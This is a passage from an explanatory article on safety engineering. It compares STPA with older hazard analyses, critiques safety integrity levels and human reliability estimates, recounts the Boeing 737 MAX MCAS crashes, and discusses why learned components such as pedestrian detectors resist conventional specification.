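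Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe command. Suppose the controller closes the doors on a passenger because its process model wrongly shows the doorway as clear. The sensor may have failed, its signal may have arrived late, or the designers may never have provided a sensor for the doorway. A search for failed parts would find the first cause but could easily miss the last.

#### Does STPA find more?

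STPA's supporters criticise older methods such as fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forward from the failure of each part. Thomas argues that a fault tree records what its author already had in mind. One fault tree for a real aircraft collision-avoidance system included a warning that did not appear, but not a warning that the air traffic controller did not notice.

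*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared the three methods using 21 students in three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and each group used a different method on each system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each task.

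| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took the longest and produced the most requirements. It also produced slightly more requirements per hour than FMEA, calculated from the averages. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. But the experiment had only nine group results, three for each method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. It also counted requirements without testing whether they would prevent accidents.

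The results also fit poorly with the STPA handbook, in which Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and much more, at much lower cost. In the experiment, STPA took about a quarter longer than FMEA, and the groups using it missed, on average, 30% of the types of requirement that the three methods found between them. Some of that difference may be due to the people rather than the method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise an earlier case study by Leveson and others, in which STPA found hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. The case study supports the claim that STPA finds more, though Leveson developed the method.

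Defenders of the older approach can also argue that critics describe it too narrowly. The reactor's HAZOP starts from deviations such as too much pressure, whatever the cause, and the STPA handbook acknowledges that this differs from methods that start with failures. STPA relies on the analyst's imagination too. Thomas wrote in 2012 that people had been applying it without rigorous procedures, and proposed a formal structure for finding unsafe commands. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) adds a formal structure for the last step, partly because beginners can get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

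STPA also produces no failure rates. Thomas defends this for flawed requirements, arguing that an engineer who knows of a flaw should fix it, and that a probability for an unknown flaw only reflects ignorance. The argument does not apply to a door sensor that wears out. STPA can identify the sensor's failure as a cause of harm, but someone still has to decide how often the sensor may fail.

### How much does an integrity level tell you?

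Critics of SILs object that nobody knows enough about software to justify a number such as "fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours". Redmill quotes a false argument that other safety engineers had warned against, that a system is SIL 3 because SIL 3 was required and the team followed the SIL 3 process. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls this reasoning circular because engineers who cannot measure the software's failure rate cannot easily check whether the process works.

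Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, finds no technical basis for the link between the recommended techniques and the failure rates, and tests it against a real project that followed a SIL 1 process. The test uses a formula for the worst failure rate that software could still have after a period of testing. Faults that cause frequent failures will probably show up in testing, and faults that almost never cause failures do little harm. The worst are in between, with an expected time to failure equal to the length of the test. Averaging over the chance that testing has already exposed each fault gives:

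*dangerous failures per hour ≤ dangerous faults remaining ÷ (2.718 × hours of testing)*

The formula assumes that testing resembles real use and that the team fixes each fault when it first causes a failure. The project had 200,000 lines of new code. Its developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. For 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gives a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures for a function in continuous use.

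The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst case was probably too pessimistic. But even Bishop's most generous extrapolation reaches only 14,000 hours. The system was still safe enough for its purpose because other protections limited the harm its failures could do. This is one project, though Bishop considers it fairly typical. A more general difficulty is that the standard recommends the same techniques for small and large programs, although a process that leaves three faults in every 1,000 lines of code leaves three in a 1,000-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program.

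A SIL also leaves out properties that matter in some systems. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed during a routine test when the power dropped briefly. It took about an hour to restart, and until then controllers had only an old radio system for talking to pilots. Quick recovery would have been a vital requirement there, but a SIL's target for the rate of dangerous failures does not cover it.

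A safety integrity level (SIL) can mean different things in different standards. Redmill compared three standards and found that one based the level on the risk reduction needed, another on how well a driver could still control the car, and the third on a combination of severity and probability. One engineer, talking about IEC 61508, told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", but of the three standards only a British military one allowed levels to be combined this way, and only under strict conditions.

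Defenders reply that a SIL is a target, not a measurement. In Fowler's account, it gives people confidence by setting standards for the equipment and appropriate rigour for the work. Redmill accepts a more modest version of the false argument, in which evidence that the team followed the process, confirmed by independent assessors, raises confidence without proving the failure rate. Measuring the rate directly is rarely practical. By the reasoning Bishop applies to the 3,000 hours, a single system would have to run for more than 11 years without a dangerous failure to support the highest failure rate SIL 1 allows with 63% confidence.

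Most critics want to repair safety integrity levels (SILs) rather than abolish them. Bishop proposes a separate name for the software level, a target for the number of dangerous faults remaining, and credit for systems that use two different programs. Redmill thinks engineers could simply state the failure rate instead of using SILs, but regards SILs as convenient and too well established to ignore. iESM's *Application Note 9*, part of a handbook on engineering safety management, still gives guidance on safety integrity but warns that people often misuse the concept.

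The defence holds as long as people treat a SIL as an instruction to developers, but not when a supplier or a safety case presents it as an achieved result, because the failure rate attached to it then looks like evidence.

### Do the newer methods replace these requirements?

STPA and ISO 21448 mostly produce more functional safety requirements. Leveson and Thomas derive functional requirements from unsafe control actions, and slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, present the ability to do this before anyone has designed the system as an advantage. The rule against opening the doors of a moving train would fit into an IEC 61508 specification once it had a SIL. IEC 61508 does not prescribe how to determine the SIL, so a team could find the requirement with STPA and set its SIL by another method.

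For cars, Nolte and colleagues recommend that the team do a single hazard analysis of the vehicle's behaviour before asking about causes. A collision with a pedestrian might result from a broken controller, a sensor's limits, a gap in the specification or an error by a learned component. The safety goal of preventing the collision is the same in each case, and the team then uses the standard that fits the cause. The 33 km/h limit near parked vehicles, for instance, comes from an analysis of the kind ISO 21448 describes. But a fault could make the car ignore the limit, so the limit also needs an ASIL under ISO 26262.

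The unknown scenarios still have no requirement of this kind. Nolte and colleagues say carmakers should keep monitoring their vehicles in traffic and reassess the risk when an assumption from development turns out to be wrong. In severe cases, they say, the carmaker should be able to take the whole fleet off the road until it has fixed the problem.

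## How do safety requirements account for people?

Safety requirements account for people mostly through assumptions. An engineer can specify how fast a valve must close and test whether it does, but can only estimate what an operator, driver or pilot will do. That estimate determines how reliable the equipment has to be.

The analysis considers people in several roles. At the reactor, an operator can cause the overpressure by opening the wrong valve, so the team counts that mistake among the events that start an accident. An operator who hears an alarm and stops the feed is part of a safety function, along with the alarm's sensor and the valve that closes. A technician testing the trip can leave it disabled. Drivers and pilots are often the last protection when equipment malfunctions. They are outside the safety function, but designers accept less reliable equipment because they expect the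 driver or pilot to cope.

The usual hardware calculation can leave out human error. If a technician forgets to reconnect the reactor's trip after one yearly test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, the trip is out of action for 1% of the time. Its PFD rises from 0.0044 to about 0.014, which takes it from SIL 2 to SIL 1, although every component still meets its failure rate. Guidance on operators does not necessarily cover this kind of error. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers people who respond to alarms, but not people whose mistakes start an accident or people who design, maintain and test the equipment.

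### What IEC 61508 asks for

IEC 61508 has few requirements about people. According to a note in the draft third edition on BSI's consultation page, a person can be part of a safety-related system, but the document does not cover human factors requirements in detail. Human factors are the features of a job, a person and an organisation that affect how people behave at work.

Kosmowski (2015), in *Designing issues of the alarm system in context of functional safety*, summarises the standard's requirements for human factors. The hazard analysis should cover human error, rare modes of operation and foreseeable misuse. Displays and controls should suit the operators' abilities and training, and should tolerate mistakes. Kosmowski considers these requirements insufficient for engineers to address human factors systematically, and describes a proposed framework that requires more human-factors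 work at higher SILs. At SIL 2, for example, the design team would identify the key tasks of operators and maintainers, describe where they work, review the critical tasks and train everyone involved.

The third edition of IEC 61508 limits its human factors requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to outside guidance, according to Genorma's list of changes. It also has more detailed requirements on people's competence. The IEC had planned a separate standard on human factors and functional safety, but it "fell through", according to Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*. Ladkin, who worked on the new text, wrote that the project might revive once key people had more time.

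There is plenty of outside guidance, but not all of it is binding. IEC's *Guidance on human aspects of dependability* (2010) contains only recommendations, and its scope excludes use for certification.

It may be reasonable to leave the details of human factors to others, because a control room, a car and a hospital ward need different displays and training. But Wiggins (2024), in *Human Factors in Functional Safety Assessment*, argues that IEC 61508 takes a mechanistic view of people and misses failures caused by stress, fatigue or poor motivation. These conditions affect designers as well as operators, so a tired engineer's mistake in the specification could become a systematic failure. Wiggins proposes audits by several assessors from different backgrounds, because one person's judgement of a workplace culture is likely to be biased.

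### Credit for answering an alarm

In the process industry, an alarm with an operator's response is usually credited with a tenfold reduction in risk, or a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. It considers 0.01 the best achievable, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Kosmowski advises against claiming anything lower, even for a simple task with several alarms.

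If an owner claims that an alarm reduces risk by up to a factor of ten, HSE expects more documentation, training and testing than for an ordinary alarm. Above a factor of ten, the complete function, including the operator, becomes a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. For these larger claims, EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, also includes the operator's action in the probability of failure on demand (PFD) and requires a design that meets safety integrity level (SIL) 1 or higher. If the operator fails on 1 demand in 20, the PFD of the whole function cannot be lower than 0.05, even with a SIL 2 alarm panel.

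A safety-related alarm also has to look and behave differently from the hundreds of others in a control room. HSE summarises EEMUA's advice that such an alarm should have the highest priority, stay in view while it is active, and normally be independent of the process control system. The operator needs a written procedure for it that is simple, obvious and always the same. The owner should state and verify the workload and performance it claims for the operator.

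Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, points out that even the ordinary tenfold credit depends on the instrument working, nobody having suppressed the alarm, and the operator knowing what to do. Sometimes two people have to act, as when a control room operator radios a colleague to close a valve by hand. If each does the right thing 90% of the time, independently of the other, both do so only 81% of the time. Each would need to succeed about 95% of the time for the pair to earn the credit.

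#### An alarm at the reactor

The first obstacle to claiming credit for an operator's response at the reactor is time. In the worst case, the pressure climbs from its normal 8 bar to 12 bar in 40 seconds. Kosmowski says an operator needs at least 3 to 5 minutes, depending on the hazard, before a response can be expected to succeed. The owner could therefore claim no credit for a high-pressure alarm. The owner would need an earlier warning, such as an alarm on falling cooling-water flow, and a reaction slow enough to leave several minutes before the pressure starts to climb.

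The owner might find such warnings for both causes of overpressure and rely on them instead of the relief valve. An operator who misses 1 alarm in 10 protects the reactor no better than the clogged relief valve did, so the trip would again need a PFD of 0.0005, or SIL 3.

The trip's new requirement depends on the figure assumed for the operator. If operators miss half the alarms, ruptures will occur once in 20,000 years, five times too often, even though the trip meets SIL 3. Testing the trip would not reveal the problem. The owner would have to observe how operators respond to these alarms, which occur only about once in five years.

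### Estimating how often a person fails

Analysts who want a better figure than 0.1 use human reliability analysis, a set of methods for estimating how often people fail at a defined task. One widely used method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams introduced in 1985. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) sets out its tables and formula.

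The analyst first matches the task to one of nine general types, each with a basic probability of failure. The next step is to pick out the conditions that make errors more likely, from a list of 38. Every condition has a maximum multiplier, which applies when the condition is as bad as it can be. The analyst judges what proportion of that maximum effect is present, and calculates a factor for each condition:

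*factor = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion present + 1*

For the reactor, the closest task type is moving a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. Its basic probability of failure is 0.003. Shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and an unfamiliar situation by up to 17. Suppose the analyst judges that 40% of the full time pressure is present, since the operator has minutes and not seconds, and 20% of the full unfamiliarity, since the operator has practised the response but never needed it:

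*time pressure: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5*

*unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 4.2*

*probability of failure = 0.003 × 5 × 4.2 = 0.063*

The operator would fail about 1 time in 16, which is just low enough to support the tenfold credit if the sensor, alarm and valve together add less than 0.037 to the probability of failure.

The 0.003, the 11 and the 17 come from HEART's tables, but the two proportions are the analyst's own judgement, and they have a large effect:

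| Share of full time pressure | Share of full unfamiliarity | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.023 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.063 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.155 |

The owner could consider claiming SIL 1 for the alarm with the lowest estimate, but with the highest the alarm would not qualify for even the tenfold credit. The choice of task type matters as much. If the analyst classed the response as a complex task needing a high level of skill, the basic probability would be 0.16, and the same two conditions would raise it to 3.36. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, explains that analysts treat any result above 1 as certain failure.

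Williams later checked the multipliers against newer research with Bell, a colleague from the Health and Safety Laboratory. For *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016), they went through about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 with usable data. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, some because they found no new evidence either way. They also added two, distraction and time of day. People are least reliable at about 3 a.m., when errors are up to 2.4 times as common as at their best hour. The full time-of-day effect would raise the reactor estimate from 0.063 to 0.15. The review supports the idea that these conditions cause errors, but Bell and Williams acknowledge that the size of each effect is less certain. HSE and Williams's own company paid for the work.

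### How the estimates compare with real crews

The best check on such methods is to predict how crews will perform and then watch them. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, supported an international study that did this on a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to estimate how likely fourteen crews of licensed nuclear operators were to fail at particular actions. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the researchers who assessed their performance did not know the predictions.

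In one scenario, a steam generator tube leaked, and the crew had to identify and isolate the leaking generator. All 14 crews did this in the simple version. In a harder version, the radiation readings that normally point to the leak also failed, and 7 of the 14 did not isolate the generator as required. In another scenario, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, and two of the three water-level readings were wrong. Crews had to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry, but 7 of the 10 analysed did not. Some were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not question the readings.

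The analysts' estimates for the same action typically differed by a factor of about 10 in the water-supply scenarios and up to 100 in the tube-leak scenarios, even after the NRC's researchers excluded the highest and lowest estimate for each. Many teams underestimated the hardest actions. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so an owner could not correct for the error by choosing a reliably strict one. The study rated HEART's numerical predictions as fair. They were among the best for the tube leak but did less well for the loss of water.

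Most of the methods also erred in the other direction, giving too little weight to a crew's ability to recover. Analysts usually assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail at the next step. But every crew that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Unlike a stuck valve, which stays stuck until somebody repairs it, a crew can notice new information and correct its mistake.

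The NRC's study had too few crews to check small probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails, the true probability of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. That range includes both the usual credit of 0.1 and the best case of 0.01, so an owner could not use that result to choose between them.

A follow-up study in the United States assigned most methods to two teams each, to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) report in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* that estimates from teams using the same method were usually within a factor of 10 of each other. The analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers, which may have helped. Many still underestimated the hardest action, which all four crews failed.

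An older validation gave more favourable results. *Estimating the impact of label design*, an article on medication errors, summarises work by Kirwan and others in which HEART and two similar methods had an average precision of 72%. An estimate counted as precise if it was within a factor of 10 of the known value. Each SIL spans a factor of 10, so a "precise" estimate could still put the requirement on the reactor's trip one level too low. The NRC has since acknowledged that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect its decisions.

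Human reliability analysis is more convincing as a way to identify how people might fail than as a way to estimate how likely they are to fail. In the Halden study, teams that wrote detailed accounts of what could go wrong often described what the crews later did, but their probability estimates were no better than those of other teams. If an account describes a crew too busy with a procedure to look at the water levels, a designer can see what to change.

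### How many drivers can cope?

Carmakers make a similar estimate when they rate controllability. ISO 26262 defines the ratings by the share of drivers or other people in traffic who could avoid the harm:

| Rating | Who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | People in general |
| C1 | 99% or more |
| C2 | At least 90%, but less than 99% |
| C3 | Less than 90% |

Moving from C3 to C1 lowers the ASIL by two letters and requires a lot of evidence. To have 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers can cope, a carmaker would need 299 drivers to face the fault and all of them to succeed. ISO 26262 states that a test this large may not be feasible, so teams often have to rely on expert judgement for C1.

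For C2, the standard accepts a much smaller test from a European code of practice for driver assistance systems. Twenty ordinary drivers, who do not know what is about to happen, each experience the fault on a test track or in a simulator. If all 20 keep control, the carmaker can use the result to support a C2 rating.

This is weaker evidence than the definition of C2 suggests. Twenty successes out of 20 show with 95% confidence that at least about 85% of drivers can cope, and showing 90% would take 29 out of 29. Still, the test is not easy to pass. If exactly 90% of drivers could handle the fault, at least one of the 20 would lose control in nearly 9 tests out of 10, so if a car passes, probably more than 90% of drivers can handle the fault.

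The choice of drivers and conditions is a bigger weakness. Volunteers on a test track know someone is watching them and are probably more alert than a driver two hours into a motorway journey. The scenario also has to include every effect of the fault. If a failed sensor would set off three warnings as well as unwanted braking, a test that reproduces only the braking will make the driver's task look too easy.

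### The Boeing 737 MAX

A safety assessment with that kind of gap contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in total. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019.

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

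#### The assumed response

Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. They assumed that the pilots would quickly recognise the movement, pull back on the control column, and use the electric trim switches to reverse it. They also assumed that if the movement continued, the pilots would follow a memorised procedure and cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

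FAA guidance allowed a manufacturer to count on the correct response if pilots could make it in time, without neglecting other tasks and without exceptional skill or strength. In effect, this treated the pilots' probability of failure as zero, whereas a chemical plant would have used 0.1.

The hazard classification rested on this assumption. Boeing classed unwanted MCAS action in normal flight as "major", meaning it would add to the pilots' workload and reduce safety margins but not destroy the aircraft. The rules allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, even if a single broken part can cause it. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might not recover, the classification would have been "catastrophic". The rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours and do not allow any single failure to cause it, so a design that relied on one sensor could not have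 complied.

Applying the plant operator's figure to MCAS shows how much depended on the pilots. If MCAS failed as often as a major failure is allowed to, and pilots did not recover in 1 case out of 10, these failures would cause one crash per million flight hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Even if pilots failed to recover in only 1 case out of 100, the crash rate would be 100 times the limit.

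#### What the crews faced

On the Lion Air flight, the sensor on the captain's side read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it, and they could not confirm that the airline's technicians had tested it properly after fitting it. From take-off, the false reading made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall. It also produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

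Each time the captain trimmed the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times while the crew searched their checklists, dealt with the warnings and talked to air traffic control. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea less than 12 minutes after take-off.

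The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS, because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash. They cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight, with an extra pilot in the cockpit. That crew cut the power to the motor and completed the journey. The correct response was possible, but two out of three crews did not save the aircraft. Three flights are too few for a reliable failure rate, but they are enough to show that the correct response is not certain.

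#### What investigators recommended

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to unwanted MCAS action in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have done, but had not simulated the failed sensor, so the pilots did not have to deal with the shaking column or the other warnings. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS action in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

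The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that a fault could set off, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as expected. It recommended the same review for other large passenger aircraft. It also asked the FAA to work with human factors experts to develop better ways of validating assumptions about pilots, and to develop design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

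Some commentators blamed the pilots, and Indonesia's investigators listed the crew's handling and communication among the contributing factors. But the NTSB replied that a design should limit the consequences of human error. Boeing had also chosen the assumption before either flight and was able to test it.

#### What regulators changed

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required new procedures and simulator training. Most of these changes reduce what pilots must do, and the training prepares them for the tasks they still have.

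In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in safety assessments of significant changes to existing aircraft types. The act also required new airliners to have an alerting system that helps pilots prioritise problems, with a two-year deadline for designs already awaiting approval. Two further versions of the 737 MAX missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them in 2022. In return, Boeing has to add another check on the angle sensors and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

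### What designers can require

The changes to MCAS are requirements on equipment, and engineers can verify them in the usual way. The same approach works for an alarm. For the reactor, with illustrative figures, the requirement might read:

> If the cooling-water flow falls below its safe minimum, an alarm shall sound at least 10 minutes before the reactor pressure could reach 10 bar. The alarm shall be separate from the process control system and stay on display until the flow recovers. One operator shall be able to stop the feed from the control room with a single control. No more than five other alarms shall sound in those 10 minutes. The operator shall stop the feed within 5 minutes in all of 29 unannounced simulator drills with other faults present.

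An engineer can check the time, the display, the control and the number of alarms before the plant starts up. The drills test the assumption about the operator, and 29 successes out of 29 would support a PFD of 0.1 with 95% confidence. However, the calculation treats the drills as independent. A small plant may have only 10 operators, and repeating the drill with the same people would mostly show that they had learned it.

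An owner can also accept requirements on how the plant is run, such as yearly training, limits on overtime, and a second person to check that technicians have reconnected the trip. These requirements bind the organisation, which can keep records and change its practices when an audit finds a fault.

Nobody can set a PFD for a person the way a buyer sets one for a valve. A requirement that the operator shall miss no more than 1 alarm in 10 gives a designer nothing to build and doesn't help the operator meet it. Asking people to concentrate harder is no better. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) describes a farm where everyone believed that taking care was enough to prevent reversing accidents. A driver whose tractor had no mirrors was looking over one shoulder when he backed a manure spreader over a colleague on the other side.

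If the reactor's operators miss alarms in the drills, the owner can warn them earlier, remove competing alarms or simplify the response. If they still miss too many, the owner has to stop claiming the tenfold credit and use equipment to provide the missing risk reduction.

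## Why can a learned component not be specified in the usual way?

The usual chain from hazard to requirement to design depends on a complete written description of what a component must do, and engineers cannot write one for many learned components. A learned component is still equipment, so its maker can copy it exactly and test it continuously, which no plant owner can do with a human operator.

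A car that brakes automatically may use a camera-based pedestrian detector. The hazard is that the car hits a pedestrian, and the safety goal is to prevent this. Engineers can refine most of this goal in the usual way, into a stopping distance, a braking force and a number of images per second. They can also require the detector to find every pedestrian within 10 metres, and trace this requirement back to the hazard. But they cannot take the next step, which is to specify which images contain a pedestrian.

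Salay and Czarnecki illustrate the difficulty by trying to define a pedestrian. An upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is very probably a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out anyone who is in a wheelchair, has one arm or has their head hidden. A rule that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall holds for almost everyone, but a litter bin satisfies it too. More detail does not help, because a rule about legs needs a definition of a leg, and the camera supplies only a grid of brightness and colour values.

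By contrast, Salay and Czarnecki consider "detect obstacles within 10 metres" fully specifiable, because radar or laser sensors can measure whether something is there. That requirement could be enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things. A car that also has to predict movement needs the harder-to-specify category, because it must distinguish a person, who may step into the road without warning, from a stationary object such as a litter bin.

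### Examples in place of a definition

Developers therefore describe pedestrians by example. According to the National Academies, the data specify how a learned component should behave, but this specification is always incomplete. Unlike the blade requirement's "5 mm or more", a training set covers only the cases in it. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. Most of them are noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to collect.

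Developers fill the gaps between training examples by assuming that an image between two examples should get an answer between their labels. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty with this interpolation. Training also cannot serve as verification, because a close match with the examples mainly shows that the training worked.

The labels are a weak point too. A person drawing boxes around pedestrians may miss one or place a box badly. People also disagree about categories, and the same person may label the same item differently at different times. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment by Kulesza and others in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. A labelling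 tool that gave people more structure improved their consistency.

The 81% figure should not be applied to pedestrians, who are probably easier to recognise than the category of a web page. But a labeller still has to decide whether a driver climbing out of a car, or a reflection in a shop window, counts as a pedestrian. If two labellers decide differently, the training set contains contradictory requirements, and no reviewer will see them side by side as they might in a document.

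Borderline cases also occur on real roads. In March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin (2024) recounts in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the car had sensed her, but its classification of her kept changing during the five seconds before the collision. There were other causes, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking system.

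### Nothing to trace or review

A trained detector consists of a fairly short general program and millions of numbers, called weights. The program multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the products, and repeats the process on the results with more weights. With different weights, the same program could tell cats from dogs. Everything specific to pedestrians is in the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

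An assessor who wants to know how the detector handles wheelchairs therefore has no passage to read. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "semantic gap", meaning that no specification links particular inputs to particular outputs. The paper adds that engineers cannot isolate one piece of the component's behaviour, so they cannot trace a requirement to the part that fulfils it.

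Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, also loses most of its value. In the reactor's controller, full coverage means that the tests have at least run the instructions that close the valve. In many neural networks, a single image runs every line of the program, so a test with one picture of an empty road would reach 100% coverage.

### How much of ISO 26262 still applied

Two studies tried to measure how much of the car industry's standard applies to learned components. In one of them, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition, 34 of them for individual units of software. They judged that about 40% of those 34 did not apply to learned components. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a set of weights. A walkthrough, in which engineers go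 through a design together, would need adapting. Fault injection carries over, since testers can break connections in the network or change its weights and watch the result. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over directly were for the lower ASILs.

Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 follow-up treated the missing specification and a design that people cannot interpret as separate causes of the problem. They scored how much of the standard's verification and testing would still be usable under each, giving more weight to methods that the standard recommends more strongly.

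| What the engineers have | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| A design they can interpret, but no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but a design they cannot interpret | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector usually lacks both. The follow-up gives no score for that case, but methods that need either one cannot be used, so at most 26% of the verification and 52% of the testing can still be done.

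These figures are the researchers' own judgements about an edition that ISO replaced in 2018. They count the methods that apply, not the faults those methods would catch, so losing 40% of the methods could remove much more or much less than 40% of the protection.

Later work has moved away from lists of techniques. Locherer and colleagues report that the first documents to combine AI and safety, UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, all call for a safety case argued for the particular system. This avoids the awkwardness of applying rules about variable names to a neural network, but it does not supply the missing step. Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the requirements for the whole vehicle as given and does not explain how to derive requirements for the learned component from them.

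### Random or systematic?

Engineers also disagree about how to classify a learned component's mistakes, and their answer determines whether the mistakes belong in the failure calculation.

A learned component's failures can be called systematic because a detector that has stopped learning gives the same answer every time it receives exactly the same image, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. If it misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss that pedestrian whenever it receives that image, and so will the detector in every other car with the same software. The Boeing 787's generator controllers likewise shared a fault. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) also treats biased training data and fragile models as systematic errors, like ordinary software bugs.

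But nobody can list the images that the detector will miss, and cars come across them at a frequency that depends on the traffic and the weather. Pai uses this to define a probability of failure:

*probability of failure = sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the component gets wrong*

Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 20 at night. If a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians happen at night, it misses about 1 in 170 overall. In winter, when the share at night rises to 40%, it misses about 1 in 49, so its failure rate more than triples even though the detector has not changed or worn out.

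#### The case for a failure budget

Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that such errors should be treated as random. They reason that learned models are statistical models, so their errors should use up part of the allowance for dangerous random failures. The reactor's trip is allowed to fail on 0.005 of demands, and its hardware accounts for 0.0044. If the trip depended on a learned component, that component's errors would have to fit within the remaining 0.0006.

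Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (2021), written for German workplace safety bodies, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues write that for most machine learning, it is no longer tenable to assume that software fails only systematically. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) conjectures that engineers could handle a classifier's errors like hardware failures, whose rates also vary with conditions such as temperature. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) holds that all machine-learning models are stochastic by nature.

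Chance enters when developers sample the data and train the model, but a finished detector need not involve any, so that last claim is too broad. Mattiuzzo and colleagues' main example is a component that keeps learning during operation, which gives less support for treating a fixed one as random. A better argument for a failure budget is that engineers usually assume careful development makes software failures negligible, and they cannot assume that about a detector that makes mistakes in every round of testing.

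#### Where the comparison with hardware fails

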